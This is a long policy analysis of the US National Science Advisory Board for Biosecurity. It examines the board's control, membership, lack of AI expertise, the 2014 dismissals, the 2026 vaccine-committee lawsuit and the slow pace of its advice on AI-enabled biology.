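A statute can extend oversight to privately funded work, as the Federal Select Agent Program does. Under the program, which is based on laws Congress passed in 2002, anyone who wants to possess a listed pathogen or toxin must register and undergo a federal background investigation. These rules would apply to a private automated laboratory that handled a listed virus, but not to a company that stored only a model's weights, since a computer file is not a listed pathogen.

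Advice on the five examples would therefore have very different prospects:

- The agency that runs the pathogen archive could restrict access to the most sensitive data itself.
- NIH could attach release terms to the grant for the protein-design model, provided it did so before the scientists published the weights.
- The team behind the genome model could avoid similar terms by declining the federal grant and asking the foundation for more money.
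- The private laboratory would have to follow any conditions attached to its customers' grants, but could run other customers' experiments without them.
- Federal funders could tell their grantees which chatbots to use, but the company could go on selling an unsafe one to everybody else.

The government has already tried to regulate a market through its customers. Its November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA gives suppliers a reason to seek certification, but buyers without federal life-science funding may still use uncertified suppliers. Earlier that year, a group that included scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies had asked Congress to make screening mandatory, which would have removed that option.

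The board has faced this obstacle before. In 2016 and again in 2023, it recommended equivalent oversight for the riskiest pathogen research, regardless of who funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* noted that agencies could adopt many, but not all, of the board's 2023 recommendations on their own. Kuiken's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) included an option for Congress to extend federal oversight to some private research while assessing the effects of AI. In July 2026, the government was still promising to explore the idea.

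## Who controls the board's agenda, members and resources?

Most of the AI charge falls within the board's mandate, but the board cannot meet to work on it until a government employee calls a meeting. Officials also choose the members, set the budget and control nearly every step between a question and a published answer.

### From a question to a report

The board's work starts with a charge from government officials. NIH's website describes the board as addressing issues "at the request of the United States Government", and officials wrote all the charges posted there. In one earlier charge, OSTP and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, told the board which policies to examine and which parts to reconsider, including the list of pathogens the policies covered. Such a detailed charge helps the board produce something officials can use, but it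 also makes the board's work depend on their plans. When the 2024 policy ended, the board could not rewrite the AI charge to fit its replacement.

The 2024 charter is less restrictive than this practice suggests. Only the duties concerning maximum-containment laboratories depend on a request from the Secretary. The board "shall provide" advice on the oversight of biomedical research whether or not the Secretary requests it. In 2012, NIH's *About NSABB* page listed advice on dual-use policy among the things the board gave "as requested". Under the current wording, members could take up a new question about AI without being asked, but they would still need a meeting to do so.

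The NIH Director picks a member of NIH's staff as the Designated Federal Officer, who calls the board's meetings and approves the agendas. The officer must attend every meeting, can end one in the public interest, and chairs when the official to whom the board reports tells them to. FACA requires an officer with similar powers for every advisory committee. The charter gives an estimate of about three meetings a year but makes them "as-needed", so an officer who calls none has probably broken no rule.

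Working groups may include outsiders, but the full board must deliberate on their advice. Unless a statute allows it, they may not report directly to a federal official. If the working group on in silico research had finished a draft in the spring of 2025, it could not have sent the draft to OSTP as its advice. It would have had to wait for a board meeting, which only the officer could call. Members can still publish their own views, though without the board's authority. According to Begley and Morgan, who covered the board for Reuters in 2014, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall co-wrote a journal editorial on contested bird flu experiments while he was a member.

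The Secretary appoints the voting members and names the chair. Members serve terms of up to four years and may then stay on until a successor arrives. NIH's *NSABB Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that all 16 voting members attended the February 2022 meeting, including the five who remained in September 2026. Unless the Secretary has reappointed those five since, their terms have run out, and he could replace any of them by naming a successor.

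The empty seats alone do not prevent the board from working. A quorum is a majority of the appointed members, so three of the five could hold a vote. Few people would give much weight to a report on AI from three members, but the board could have met to discuss such a report.

### A fifth of one person's time

The 2024 charter puts the board's running costs, mainly members' pay and travel, at $147,127 a year. It also allows for 0.2 of a full-time staff post, or about one day a week. NIH's *NSABB Charter* (2012) and *NSABB Charter* (2016) allowed for much more staff time.

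| Charter | Running costs per year | Staff posts | Cost of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $152,798 | 4.0 | $388,334 |
| 2016 | $274,900 | 1.5 | $156,637 |
| 2024 | $147,127 | 0.2 | $43,539 |

These are advance estimates, not adjusted for inflation, and NIH could lend the board more people in a busy year. The latest estimate was also made seven months before the AI charge. Even so, estimated staff time fell by 95% in 12 years. The members have jobs elsewhere, so they depend on staff to find evidence, arrange speakers and help with drafts.

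At the 2024 rate, a full-time post would cost nearly $218,000 a year, so the fifth of a post probably belongs to a senior official with many other duties. In 2022 the Designated Federal Officer was Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy. One day a week of such a person's time might be enough to organise three meetings a year, but it would not support serious work on seven tasks that range from testing AI models to checking their customers.

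### Is NIH the right host?

NIH runs the board and funds much of the research the board advises on. If the board recommends stricter rules, NIH's grantees face delays and NIH has to run the new reviews. At the February 2022 meeting, Tucker went over the conflict-of-interest policy with the members, but that policy does not address the interests of her employer, NIH.

The conflict matters more for some AI questions than for others. NIH has a stake in whether its grantees may publish a protein-design model or a dataset on viruses, because it wants the research it funds to spread and be used. It has much less at stake in how a company vets its chatbot customers.

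There are also good reasons for the arrangement. NIH understands the research and can act on advice by changing the terms of its grants. Hosting the board has not kept members from reaching unwelcome conclusions. In the 2012 dispute over H5N1 bird flu, the board recommended that scientists leave out experimental details that might help someone make the virus spread between people. Begley and Morgan report that the board's concerns led to a 60-day voluntary moratorium on NIH-funded H5N1 projects.

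Critics have a stronger complaint about what followed. *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014), published in the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report, described the board as "effectively sidelined" after the dispute and noted that it had not met since November 2012, although its charter called for two meetings a year. In August 2014 the Lincoln Daily News carried an unnamed former member's account that NIH had narrowed the board's responsibilities and had not followed through when members asked to study contentious subjects. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the charter, which gives members no way to insist on such studies.

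### The dismissals of July 2014

On 13 July 2014, Mary Groesch, the board's executive director at NIH, emailed 11 of its 23 voting members to say that their service was over and that officials had approved a new slate of members to replace them. Two of the 11 told Reuters they had no warning.

Two days before the board members were dismissed, federal officials had released the findings of an investigation into mishandled anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a House subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on the agency's safety lapses. Fred Upton, the Republican who chaired the full committee, asked why the board had not met in years and why nearly half its experts were being dismissed at that time.

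An NIH spokeswoman called the change routine. She said that advisory committees rotate their members to bring in fresh views, and that the government had already renewed these members' terms several times. CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* supports her point. It reports that the 11 were the last of the original members, who had served for about nine years, and that the move was "not entirely unexpected".

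Members objected mainly to how NIH handled the dismissals. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2014) reproduces a Science magazine report in which Paul Keim, one of the 11 dismissed members, said they had "no inkling" that it would happen this way. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory". Another dismissed member noticed that the 11 included almost everyone with experience of the H5N1 debate, as well as people known for speaking openly about safety.

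Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University who was not on the board, went further, telling reporters there could be "no serious doubt" that NIH meant to eliminate review of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. Later events count against his claim. On 16 October 2014 the White House began a formal reassessment of that research, with the board as its official adviser. The board met six days later. NIH's *NSABB Meeting Minutes* (2014) list a chair and 11 other regular voting members, plus ad hoc voting members. The board met seven more times by May 2017, and in 2016 it recommended wider oversight of the riskiest pathogen research.

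The removals did not prevent a review, if that was NIH's aim, but they showed how little protection members have. Officials could remove nearly half the board in one evening, with a defensible reason, when its experience would have been most useful.

### The vaccine committee goes to court

More recently, officials have gone further and removed other groups of advisers. In 2025 the CDC closed the Healthcare Infection Control Practices Advisory Committee, which advised it on preventing infections in hospitals. The health department had created the committee at its own discretion, so closing it did not require Congress's permission. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the National Science Board, which Congress created to help govern the National Science Foundation, but the law establishing the board remained in place.

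The most informative case for the biosecurity board is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 of its members on 9 June 2025 and named the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new appointments in court. On 16 March 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the groups were likely to win.

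In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) relied on FACA's rule that a committee must be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and the work it has to do. He accepted that agencies have wide discretion in striking that balance. To judge whether Kennedy had struck it, he checked the new members against the committee's charter, which calls for people who know about immunisation, public health or vaccine research.

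Murphy found that at most six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified without examining them. Six others, among them a psychiatrist and a pediatric cardiologist, appeared to have no relevant expertise, and three had some experience but too little. He did not doubt that many of the members were experts in their own fields, but he objected that a committee on vaccines needs experts on vaccines.

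Murphy also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the members. The usual process took about two years and included a broad call for candidates and a detailed review. Kennedy's took less than four months, even on the most generous estimate, and the department published no call for candidates in the Federal Register. Murphy had already found a probable violation of the balance rule, so he did not decide whether Kennedy had also exerted improper influence over the committee.

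The order suspended 13 appointments and the new committee's votes. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP vaccine schedules* quotes Murphy asking, "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" The committee had to cancel a meeting planned for that week.

The government appealed only against the block on appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Some of the appeal judges had concerns about how Murphy had written the order. In *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, Raymond (2026) reports that at the hearing on 6 October Chief Judge David Barron found it hard to tell what harm the block was meant to address. The court does not appear to have ruled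 by early December.

### What the ruling would mean for the biosecurity board

If Murphy's reasoning survives the appeal, a court could suspend a secretary's appointments to a technical committee when the appointees are unqualified for its work. The ruling gives serving members much less protection from dismissal. Murphy blocked the new appointments but did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. Kennedy could therefore probably dismiss the biosecurity board's five remaining members if he chose their successors more carefully.

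The Secretary would also have more freedom in choosing those successors. The biosecurity board's charter asks for expertise in fields such as infectious diseases, ethics and national security, and lets the Secretary decide which others are needed. A board without anyone who understood pathogens would be easy to challenge, but a board without AI specialists would be harder to challenge because the charter doesn't mention AI. The best argument for including them would come from a federal regulation that Murphy cited, which says technical committees should include people qualified for the tasks they have to perform. The AI charge includes testing AI models, so the regulation would favor appointing people who have done that.

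A challenger would have more trouble showing harm. The vaccine committee's recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover free of charge, and doctors could point to unpaid work caused by the changes in vaccine advice. The biosecurity board's advice has no automatic effect on anyone. But Murphy held that people with a direct interest in a committee's purpose are injured when its membership is unbalanced, which might let scientists or biosafety groups sue. They would still have to persuade a judge that waiting for a full trial would do lasting damage.

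In December 2025, the government also stopped requiring agencies to write a plan explaining how each committee would achieve balance. Murphy used the vaccine committee's plan as evidence against the department, but future plaintiffs may have no such document.

In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for all children without asking the vaccine committee, relying instead on recommendations from three senior officials, including Jayanta Bhattacharya, then the director of NIH. In the same ruling, Murphy found this probably unlawful, because the law and decades of practice required the CDC to hear from the committee first. Neither the biosecurity board's statute nor its charter requires anyone to consult it before changing research policy. OSTP could therefore write the 2026 policy without the board, and a lawsuit on these grounds would probably fail.

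### Abolishing the board and leaving it idle

Congress requires the biosecurity board by statute, so the Secretary cannot abolish it as the CDC abolished its infection-control committee. But the Secretary can leave seats empty and let the charter lapse, and the Designated Federal Officer can decline to call a meeting. Neglect might also produce any of these results.

An idle board is also difficult to defend in court. Judges can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but they are reluctant to supervise how well it runs a programme. The charter's "as-needed" meetings give them little to enforce. The vaccine case concerned actions that Kennedy had taken, and an official who appoints nobody and publishes nothing leaves fewer actions to challenge. Winning might not help much either, since the vaccine committee still had not met seven months after Murphy's order.

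An idle board is easier to revive than an abolished one. The board had been dormant for nearly two years when NIH revived it in 2014, about three months after dismissing 11 members. The revival required no new law.

### Should the board choose its own questions?

Critics of NIH's control can point to the former member's complaint and to the board's two long silences, one after a dispute over research that NIH funded and the other after a change of government. A panel that cannot raise a subject on its own will tend to miss risks that its sponsor would rather not discuss. In AI, those might include risks from datasets that the government paid to create.

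A defender of the present system could answer that officials seldom use advice they did not request. Somebody has to turn a recommendation into a grant condition or a rule, and an office is more likely to do that if it asked for the advice. The board's record gives this some support, since its March 2023 report answered government requests and parts of it became policy the following year.

This is a good argument for letting officials choose most of the questions, but it does not justify leaving a question unanswered once they have asked it. Officials requested the advice in the AI charge, but it went unanswered because they left office and their successors neither withdrew the question nor called a meeting to answer it. Unrequested advice can also reach people outside the agency that sponsors the board. A warning about releasing a model's weights would be useful to journal editors, developers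 and members of Congress even if NIH ignored it.

NIH's power to decide whether the board meets does more damage than its power to choose the board's subjects. If the members could have met without NIH's permission, they could at least have told the new administration that their charge no longer matched the policy and asked for a better charge.

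## Does the board have the expertise the questions need?

To ask for a better charge, the members would have had to see what was wrong with the old one, and much of it concerned machine learning. On 1 September 2026, NIH listed five voting members, none with a post in computing or AI:

- Rachel Levinson, the chair, directs national research initiatives at Arizona State University. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Rachel Levinson, MA* page, she has worked in national science policy for 25 years.
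- Shannon Benjamin works on environmental health and safety at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers cells for other businesses.
- Karmella Haynes is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Georgia Tech and Emory University.
- Syra Madad runs the programme that prepares New York City's public hospitals for especially dangerous infections.
- Dennis Metzger is an emeritus professor of immunology at Albany Medical College.

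Job titles are an imperfect guide to what people know. Levinson and Haynes, for example, also sat on the working group for in silico research, so they had at least begun to study it. But nobody on the list appears to build or test AI models for a living.

The health department does not appear to have appointed anyone since. ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) describes the department's recruitment drive that autumn, which was for two other committees. The only related change concerns a non-voting seat. NIH's *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026) announced a new head for the infectious disease institute, whose acting director had been on the board's list of government representatives.

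The board lacked computing expertise even before its current vacancies. The roster in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) lists 16 voting members, none of them a computer scientist. The nearest were probably Pamela Silver, a systems biologist at Harvard, and Alex John London, an ethicist who has published on AI. A membership list from NSABB (2016) has 22 voting members, most of them biologists or physicians and none with a post in computer science. If the Secretary filled the 20 vacancies with people like the former members, the board would gain a lot of expertise in pathogens but little in AI.

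The board has also lost a link to the government's AI specialists. In 2016 the Commerce Department's representative came from NIST, and the board's later AI charge included an instruction to build on NIST's guidance. By 2026 Commerce had no representative on the board.

### Twenty-one fields, none of them computing

The 2024 charter names five core fields from the statute: biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security. It suggests 21 others. About half concern living things and disease, from virology and epidemiology to plant health and food production. Others concern security and law, including intelligence, biodefence, law enforcement and export controls. The rest include scientific publishing, radiation safety, "industry perspective" and "public perspective". Neither list includes computing, statistics, machine learning or software security.

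HHS listed 25 fields of expertise in the board's March 2008 charter and repeated them in 2016. The 2024 list is shorter mainly because officials reorganized it. Bioethics and national security moved into the core fields. Experience on university biosafety committees seems to have merged with laboratory biosafety, and HHS dropped experience on an NIH committee on recombinant DNA. HHS added no fields, so the 2024 list describes much the same board as the 2008 list, although HHS approved the newer list more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

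The Secretary could still appoint a computer scientist, because the list is only a set of suggestions. A specialist in genomics might also know a good deal about computing. But an official who uses the list to look for gaps in the membership would not notice a lack of computing expertise.

### What the AI questions call for

The AI charge requires at least four kinds of knowledge, and few people have more than two of them.

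Answering these questions requires someone who knows how to design a test of an AI model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so few novices finished the core tasks that the researchers could not rule out a large benefit from AI. A good evaluator tries to foresee such problems and chooses what to compare the model with, since a model that only matches a search engine adds little danger.

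Someone else has to judge how training data affect what a model can do. Removing data on dangerous viruses may not help much if the model can learn the same patterns from harmless related viruses. The third kind of knowledge is which safeguards still work once anyone can download the model's weights. People who attack models for a living have this knowledge, because finding out requires trying to remove the safeguards.

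The board also needs people who have worked with viruses or proteins in the lab and can tell whether a design made on a computer would work in a cell. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, divides the policy problem in a similar way and discusses general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools separately.

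### Should a federally funded model be released openly?

Suppose a university laboratory has used an NIH grant to train a model on thousands of measurements of a virus's surface protein. The model predicts which mutations would stop antibodies from recognising the protein. The scientists want to publish the model's weights so that vaccine makers can use them, and NIH asks the board whether to agree. The board would have to answer at least seven smaller questions. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the members' listed posts.

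| Question | Who could answer it | Voting members with a related background |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | Specialist in machine learning and biological data | None evident |
| What can it do that older tools cannot? | Designer of model evaluations, with a virologist | None evident for the evaluation |
| Would the predicted viruses work? | Virologist or immunologist with laboratory experience | Metzger, perhaps Haynes |
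| Would safeguards survive release? | Specialist in machine-learning security | None evident |
| Who could misuse the predictions, and what else would they need? | Biosafety and intelligence specialists | Benjamin and Madad, in part |
| What would be lost by restricting access? | Vaccine developers, public health specialists, ethicists | Madad and Metzger, in part |
| What conditions can NIH impose? | Lawyer or science policy specialist | Levinson |

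The data specialist would first check whether the measurements were already public. If they were, another group could train a similar model, so withholding this one would achieve less. If they came from new experiments, the weights might contain information that nobody else has.

The evaluator would then test the model on mutations the scientists had kept out of its training, and compare its results with a simple baseline, such as a list of mutations already seen in patients. A virologist would have to help choose the test, because a model might do well on single mutations, which are easy to measure, but badly on the combinations that matter in a real outbreak.

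Even a correct prediction might not describe a dangerous virus. A mutation that hides the protein from antibodies can also damage the part the virus uses to enter cells. The virologist could check some predictions with harmless particles that carry the protein but cannot spread. Making the full virus would be a more realistic test, but the 2026 policy might bar federal funding for it.

Suppose those checks show that most of the predicted variants infect cells poorly. A board made up only of biologists might then recommend release. The security specialist would object that the virologist had tested only today's model, and that people could build others from it after publication. The specialist could retrain a copy with the data and computing power an outsider might obtain, and see whether its predictions improve. The worry is realistic, since outsiders have already restored part of what Evo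 2's developers left out.

If retraining helped a lot, the board might recommend that the university host the model and let approved scientists use it. The public health and vaccine specialists would have to explain the drawbacks, for example for a company that cannot send confidential sequences to an outside server. If retraining barely helped, and older tools did nearly as well, open release would be easier to defend. Levinson's experience would help the board turn either answer into a grant condition, but the present members would have to accept the answers about data, testing and retraining without being able to check them.

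### How the National Academies staffed the same subject

The committee behind *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* had 12 members, and the biographies that the National Academies published show a very different mixture. Six had mainly computational backgrounds:

- Suman Jana of Columbia University works on computer security and machine learning.
- Amarda Shehu of George Mason University works on AI for molecular biology.
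- Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University studies how to share and analyse medical data without exposing patients.
- Kjiersten Fagnan, an applied mathematician, manages genome data at a Department of Energy institute and supported the team that built its software for screening DNA orders.
- Ethan Jackson, a computer scientist, leads Microsoft's AI platform for biosecurity.
- Alexander Titus ran AI work at a biotechnology company.

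A seventh member, the bioethicist Heidi Howard, headed Google DeepMind's tests of whether language models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The committee also included experienced biologists. Its co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a virus researcher who had served on the biosecurity board from its first meetings until 2014, and Lynda Stuart, a physician who directs an institute for protein design. Another member, Jens Kuhn, works on highly virulent viruses at a maximum-containment laboratory. For each gap in the table, the committee had at least one member with relevant experience, whom the virologists could question directly.

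A newer committee has a similar mixture. The National Academies asked it to recommend ways to manage the biosecurity risks of AI models and biological data, as part of a study of medical defences against new threats. *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 members, including an OpenAI investigator of weapons-related misuse, a former CAISI official, and a Microsoft scientist who led research on how AI-designed proteins can get past DNA screening. London is also a member. His biography gives his years on the biosecurity board as 2020 to 2025, so the government could still get his advice on AI after he left, but through another institution.

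### Could consultants fill the gap?

A defender of the board could argue that it does not need a computer scientist among its voting members, because it can invite some. It has sought outside help with a new technology before. The board's archived website shows that in October 2007 its working group on synthetic genomics held a joint roundtable on synthetic biology with a group from NIH's recombinant DNA committee. NIH took the same approach to AI when it put two computer scientists on the 2025 working group.

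Under the charter, outsiders can sit on a subcommittee alongside board members and vote on its work, but ad hoc consultants cannot vote at all. Only board members vote on the final report. Outside computer scientists could therefore write a careful chapter on testing models, and five board members from other fields could then weaken it.

The lack of a vote would matter less if the voting members could judge the technical advice themselves. Suppose one consultant tells the board that retraining the university's model would take a weekend, and another says it would take a year and a rare dataset. The voting members would have to decide whose assumptions were more realistic. An immunologist could ask good questions about the virus, but might not think to ask how much computing power each consultant had assumed. The board would also need staff to find suitable consultants, and it has very little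 staff time.

Other defenders might argue that biological judgement matters more than knowledge of AI, because the harm would come from an organism and many impressive designs fail in the laboratory. People who know only the software could easily raise an alarm over a high test score. This argument is a good reason to keep biologists in the majority, and it is probably right when the question is whether a particular design would work today. It is less convincing on customer checks, model evaluations and the release of weights, which make up much of the AI charge.

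The present board is also weaker in biology than this argument assumes. Members who have left since 2022 include Mark Denison, who headed paediatric infectious diseases at Vanderbilt, and Jacqueline Fletcher, a specialist in agricultural biosecurity. None of the five remaining members has a listed post in virology.

### The best-informed people often work for the companies

Appointing AI specialists would also raise the problem of conflicts of interest. The board's voting members are special government employees, people from outside government who work for it part-time and must follow its ethics rules. They serve as individuals, so a member from Google could not sit as Google's representative. According to the board's minutes from 2022, members must disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts, and should withdraw from a discussion if the issue could affect their interests, or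 appear to.

A few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, because they have tested the most capable models with the safeguards removed and see how customers try to misuse them. Someone who runs such tests for an AI company could tell the board a great deal about whether NIH should restrict its grantees to models whose developers vet their customers. But her employer might gain or lose business depending on the answer, so she would probably have to recuse herself. She could more easily take part in a discussion of how journals should handle virus datasets, but the board would have less need of her expertise there.

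Some university scientists also have these ties. Malin consults for Microsoft, and Jana has held a Google faculty fellowship. Benjamin's employer uses robots and software to engineer organisms, so she might already have to withdraw from a discussion of automated laboratories. Biologists have conflicts too, because stricter rules can delay their own experiments. The board has always had to manage those conflicts, but it could draw on virologists at many universities, most of whom had no stake in a particular experiment. Far fewer people have tested a leading AI company's unreleased models.

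The ethics rules allow some people from industry to serve. The National Biodefense Science Board, whose members are also special government employees, reserves four of its 13 seats for the drug, biotechnology and device industries, according to ASPR. Federal conflict-of-interest law also lets the official who appoints an advisory committee member waive a financial conflict if the need for the member's services outweighs it. A waiver would keep the expert in the discussion, but the companies' critics might then distrust a lenient report.

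The rule against voting by consultants helps here, because the board could question company staff about their tests, publish their financial interests and then decide without them. Academic computer scientists with few industry ties could hold the voting seats. The board would still depend on the companies for some facts, but it would have members who could recognise a badly designed test and ask for a better one.

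## How quickly has the board produced advice, and how quickly was it used?

Even with the right specialists, the board would have to meet, agree on an answer and persuade officials to act while the models in question were still in use. Its record since 2005 gives a rough idea of how long each step takes.

### Twenty-eight meetings in 19 years

NIH lists 28 board meetings between 30 June 2005 and 21 November 2024, which is fewer than three every two years. At the current charter's estimate of about three a year, the board would have met nearly 60 times. It met three times in a year only in 2006, 2009 and 2016, and did not meet at all in 2013, 2018, 2019 or 2021. Four long gaps between meetings make up about 44% of the period.

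| Gap between listed meetings | Length | Known reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 to October 2014 | 23 months | NIH said it had not needed the board |
| May 2017 to January 2020 | 32 months | None given on NIH's page |
| January 2020 to February 2022 | 25 months | Members were working on COVID-19 |
| January 2023 to November 2024 | 22 months | None given on NIH's page |

NIH's list of meetings leaves out at least one closed session, on 29 and 30 March 2012, when the board wrote its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). An earlier meeting seems to be missing too. The Congressional Research Service reports that the board met and agreed unanimously that a paper on the 1918 influenza virus should be published. *Science* published the paper on 7 October 2005, but NIH lists no meeting between 30 June and 21 November of that year.

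The list looks more reliable for public meetings. An NSABB working paper (2015) counts five between October 2014 and January 2016, and NIH lists the same number. Closed sessions could still have taken place during the long gaps, but board members have confirmed two of those gaps. In July 2014 a departing member told CIDRAP about 20 months of silence, and the chair described the February 2022 meeting as the first since the pandemic had interrupted the board's work.

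The first gap mattered because the board's own members had a question to take up. Michael Osterholm, one of the members dismissed in July 2014, wanted to discuss how to weigh the benefits of gain-of-function experiments against their risks. He said that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings on the subject and cancelled each at the last minute without giving a reason. The Lincoln Daily News reported that NIH did not comment on the cancellations. That October, the government formally assigned the board the same subject.

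The 2017 gap is harder to judge. The board helped plan a government workshop that September on how universities were applying the dual-use rules, and there is no sign that it left a formal request unanswered. But the government had just introduced new reviews of the riskiest pathogen research, and White House staff were supposed to have them assessed within a year of adoption. The board had recommended in 2016 that outside advisers help with such evaluations. NIH did not ask the board to judge how well the reviews worked until February 2022, more than four years after the health department adopted them.

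### From a charge to a rule

Three of the board's larger projects left enough dates to show how long the board took and how long the government took afterwards.

| Subject | Charge | Board's answer | Resulting policy | Charge to answer | Answer to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of dual use research | In the first charter; board first met June 2005 | Draft framework, April 2007 | Federal policy, March 2012; rules for institutions in force September 2015 | 22 months from first meeting | 59 months; 101 months |
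| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Report, May 2016 | Health department's review process, December 2017 | 19 months | 19 months |
| Existing oversight policies | January 2020, widened February 2022 | Report, March 2023 | The 2024 policy, due in force May 2025 | 38 months, or about 12 from the wider charge | About 26 months |

The first project began late, as the board did not meet until almost 16 months after the health department chartered it in March 2004. By July 2006 the members had approved criteria for identifying dual use research, along with advice on communicating it and on codes of conduct, but they wanted to combine the three documents into a single framework before the public commented on them. A draft framework was ready nine months later, for the meeting that NSABB (2007) describes. The board chose to take those nine months and could have released the criteria sooner.

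The government then took nearly five years to issue a policy, releasing it on 29 March 2012, the first day of the closed session on two H5N1 bird flu papers. The board wrote that the policy reflected both its own earlier advice about catching problems early and the urgency of the H5N1 discussions. The policy might have taken even longer without that dispute.

The rules for universities and other institutions took another three and a half years. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the office published a draft in February 2013, received 38 responses, issued the final policy in September 2014 and gave institutions a year to prepare. Universities needed some of that time to set up review committees and train their scientists.

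OSTP also asked in 2013 whether the rules should cover in silico experiments on the biology of the 15 pathogens and toxins in the policy. Two respondents were in favour, and two others asked for guidance if OSTP went ahead. OSTP kept the narrower scope and said it would consider expanding it later. The government did not give the board a charge devoted to computational research until November 2024, more than 11 years after OSTP raised the issue.

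The gain-of-function review went more smoothly. The board took less than seven months to finish the first part, a plan for assessing risks and benefits, which it approved unanimously (NSABB, 2015). NIH then hired a contractor to carry out the assessment. The board discussed a draft report in January 2016, revised it extensively and met on 24 May to finalise it, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016).

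Less than eight months later, the U.S. government responded with *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which asked agencies to set up reviews like those the board had recommended. The guidance was not binding, so each agency had to create its own process. The health department did so on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended a pause that had begun when the board received its charge. No other agency ever released such a process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

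The pandemic delayed the third project by about two years. In February 2022 NIH widened the charge to cover four policy documents, and officials hoped the board would finish by the end of the year, according to the board's minutes. It finished in March 2023, about three months late, which was respectable for a part-time panel with so much to review. The government took another 14 months to write the 2024 policy and then gave institutions a year to prepare.

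President Trump ordered the policy's replacement the day before it was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for it. Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy. If officials had acted as quickly on this report as they did on the gain-of-function report, the policy would have been in force by October 2024. A new president could still have replaced it, but universities would have had some experience with the rules.

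### Where the time went

Not counting the pandemic, the two later projects each took about 38 months from the charge to the date the rules took effect or were due to. The board used half of that time in the gain-of-function review and about a third in the project after it. The government took up a much larger share of the time in the earliest project.

The board can also work much faster. It received the two H5N1 papers in the autumn of 2011 and gave its first answer by the end of the year, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. After the scientists revised their papers, the board reversed its advice at a two-day session. The health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April 2012, three weeks after the session ended, according to NSABB's archived page *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

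These were narrow questions, and two journals were waiting for the answers. In March 2012 the members also relied on frameworks the board had already developed for weighing the risks and benefits of publishing dual use research. The slow project of 2005 to 2007 therefore helped the board decide quickly five years later.

A question about whether to release one AI model could be just as narrow. But the board has not answered the AI charge, so if NIH asked such a question now, the board would have no framework of its own for models, datasets or structured access.

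### Thirty-eight months of AI

If the board had started work on the AI charge immediately and kept to the pace of its last two projects, the resulting policy would take effect in January 2028, more than three years after NIH asked for advice.

AI companies have to make similar judgements much more often. In 2026 Anthropic assessed new versions of its Mythos model against its biological weapons thresholds in June, September and November, or about once every two and a half months. At that rate, it would assess about five versions during a 12-month review by the board, and about 15 between a charge and the resulting policy.

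This comparison is crude, because one version may differ little from the next, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion all three times. But the June decision was less clear-cut than earlier ones, so an adviser could not assume that the next version would get the same answer. The comparison shows how often somebody has to review new evidence, and the board has never sustained a pace close to that.

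The government's delays matter less for some AI advice than they did for pathogen research. A developer could adopt a good method for checking customers on the day the board published it, and a journal could do the same with criteria for reviewing computational papers. Advice that depends on a grant condition would still have to wait for a federal policy.

### Which advice would still be useful?

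A defender of the board could reply that slow advice can still be sound. The board's gain-of-function report supports this. The working group considered listing studies for the government to ban, but chose eight principles that officials could apply to any proposal. These required, for example, that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well and that the laboratory had shown it could do the work safely.

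The government included all eight in its 2017 guidance, with some changes in wording. It also adopted the board's description of the pathogens of concern as those likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. Officials were still using almost the same words at the board's meeting in February 2022.

The list of 15 pathogens and toxins fared worse. In 2013, one response to OSTP suggested dropping it and instead reviewing any experiment that might produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent more harmful. By February 2022, the government was asking the board whether the list still worked. In its 2026 policy, the U.S. government describes its new approach as based on risk instead of lists. The effects that concern officials have changed much less than the list, and several of the earlier effects are among the seven outcomes in the new policy.

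The board has also given advice that quickly became dated, such as its January 2023 draft recommendation against requiring dual-use review of computer-based research. That may have been a fair judgement of the tools then available, but at the board's next meeting, 22 months later, NIH asked it to study the risks in detail.

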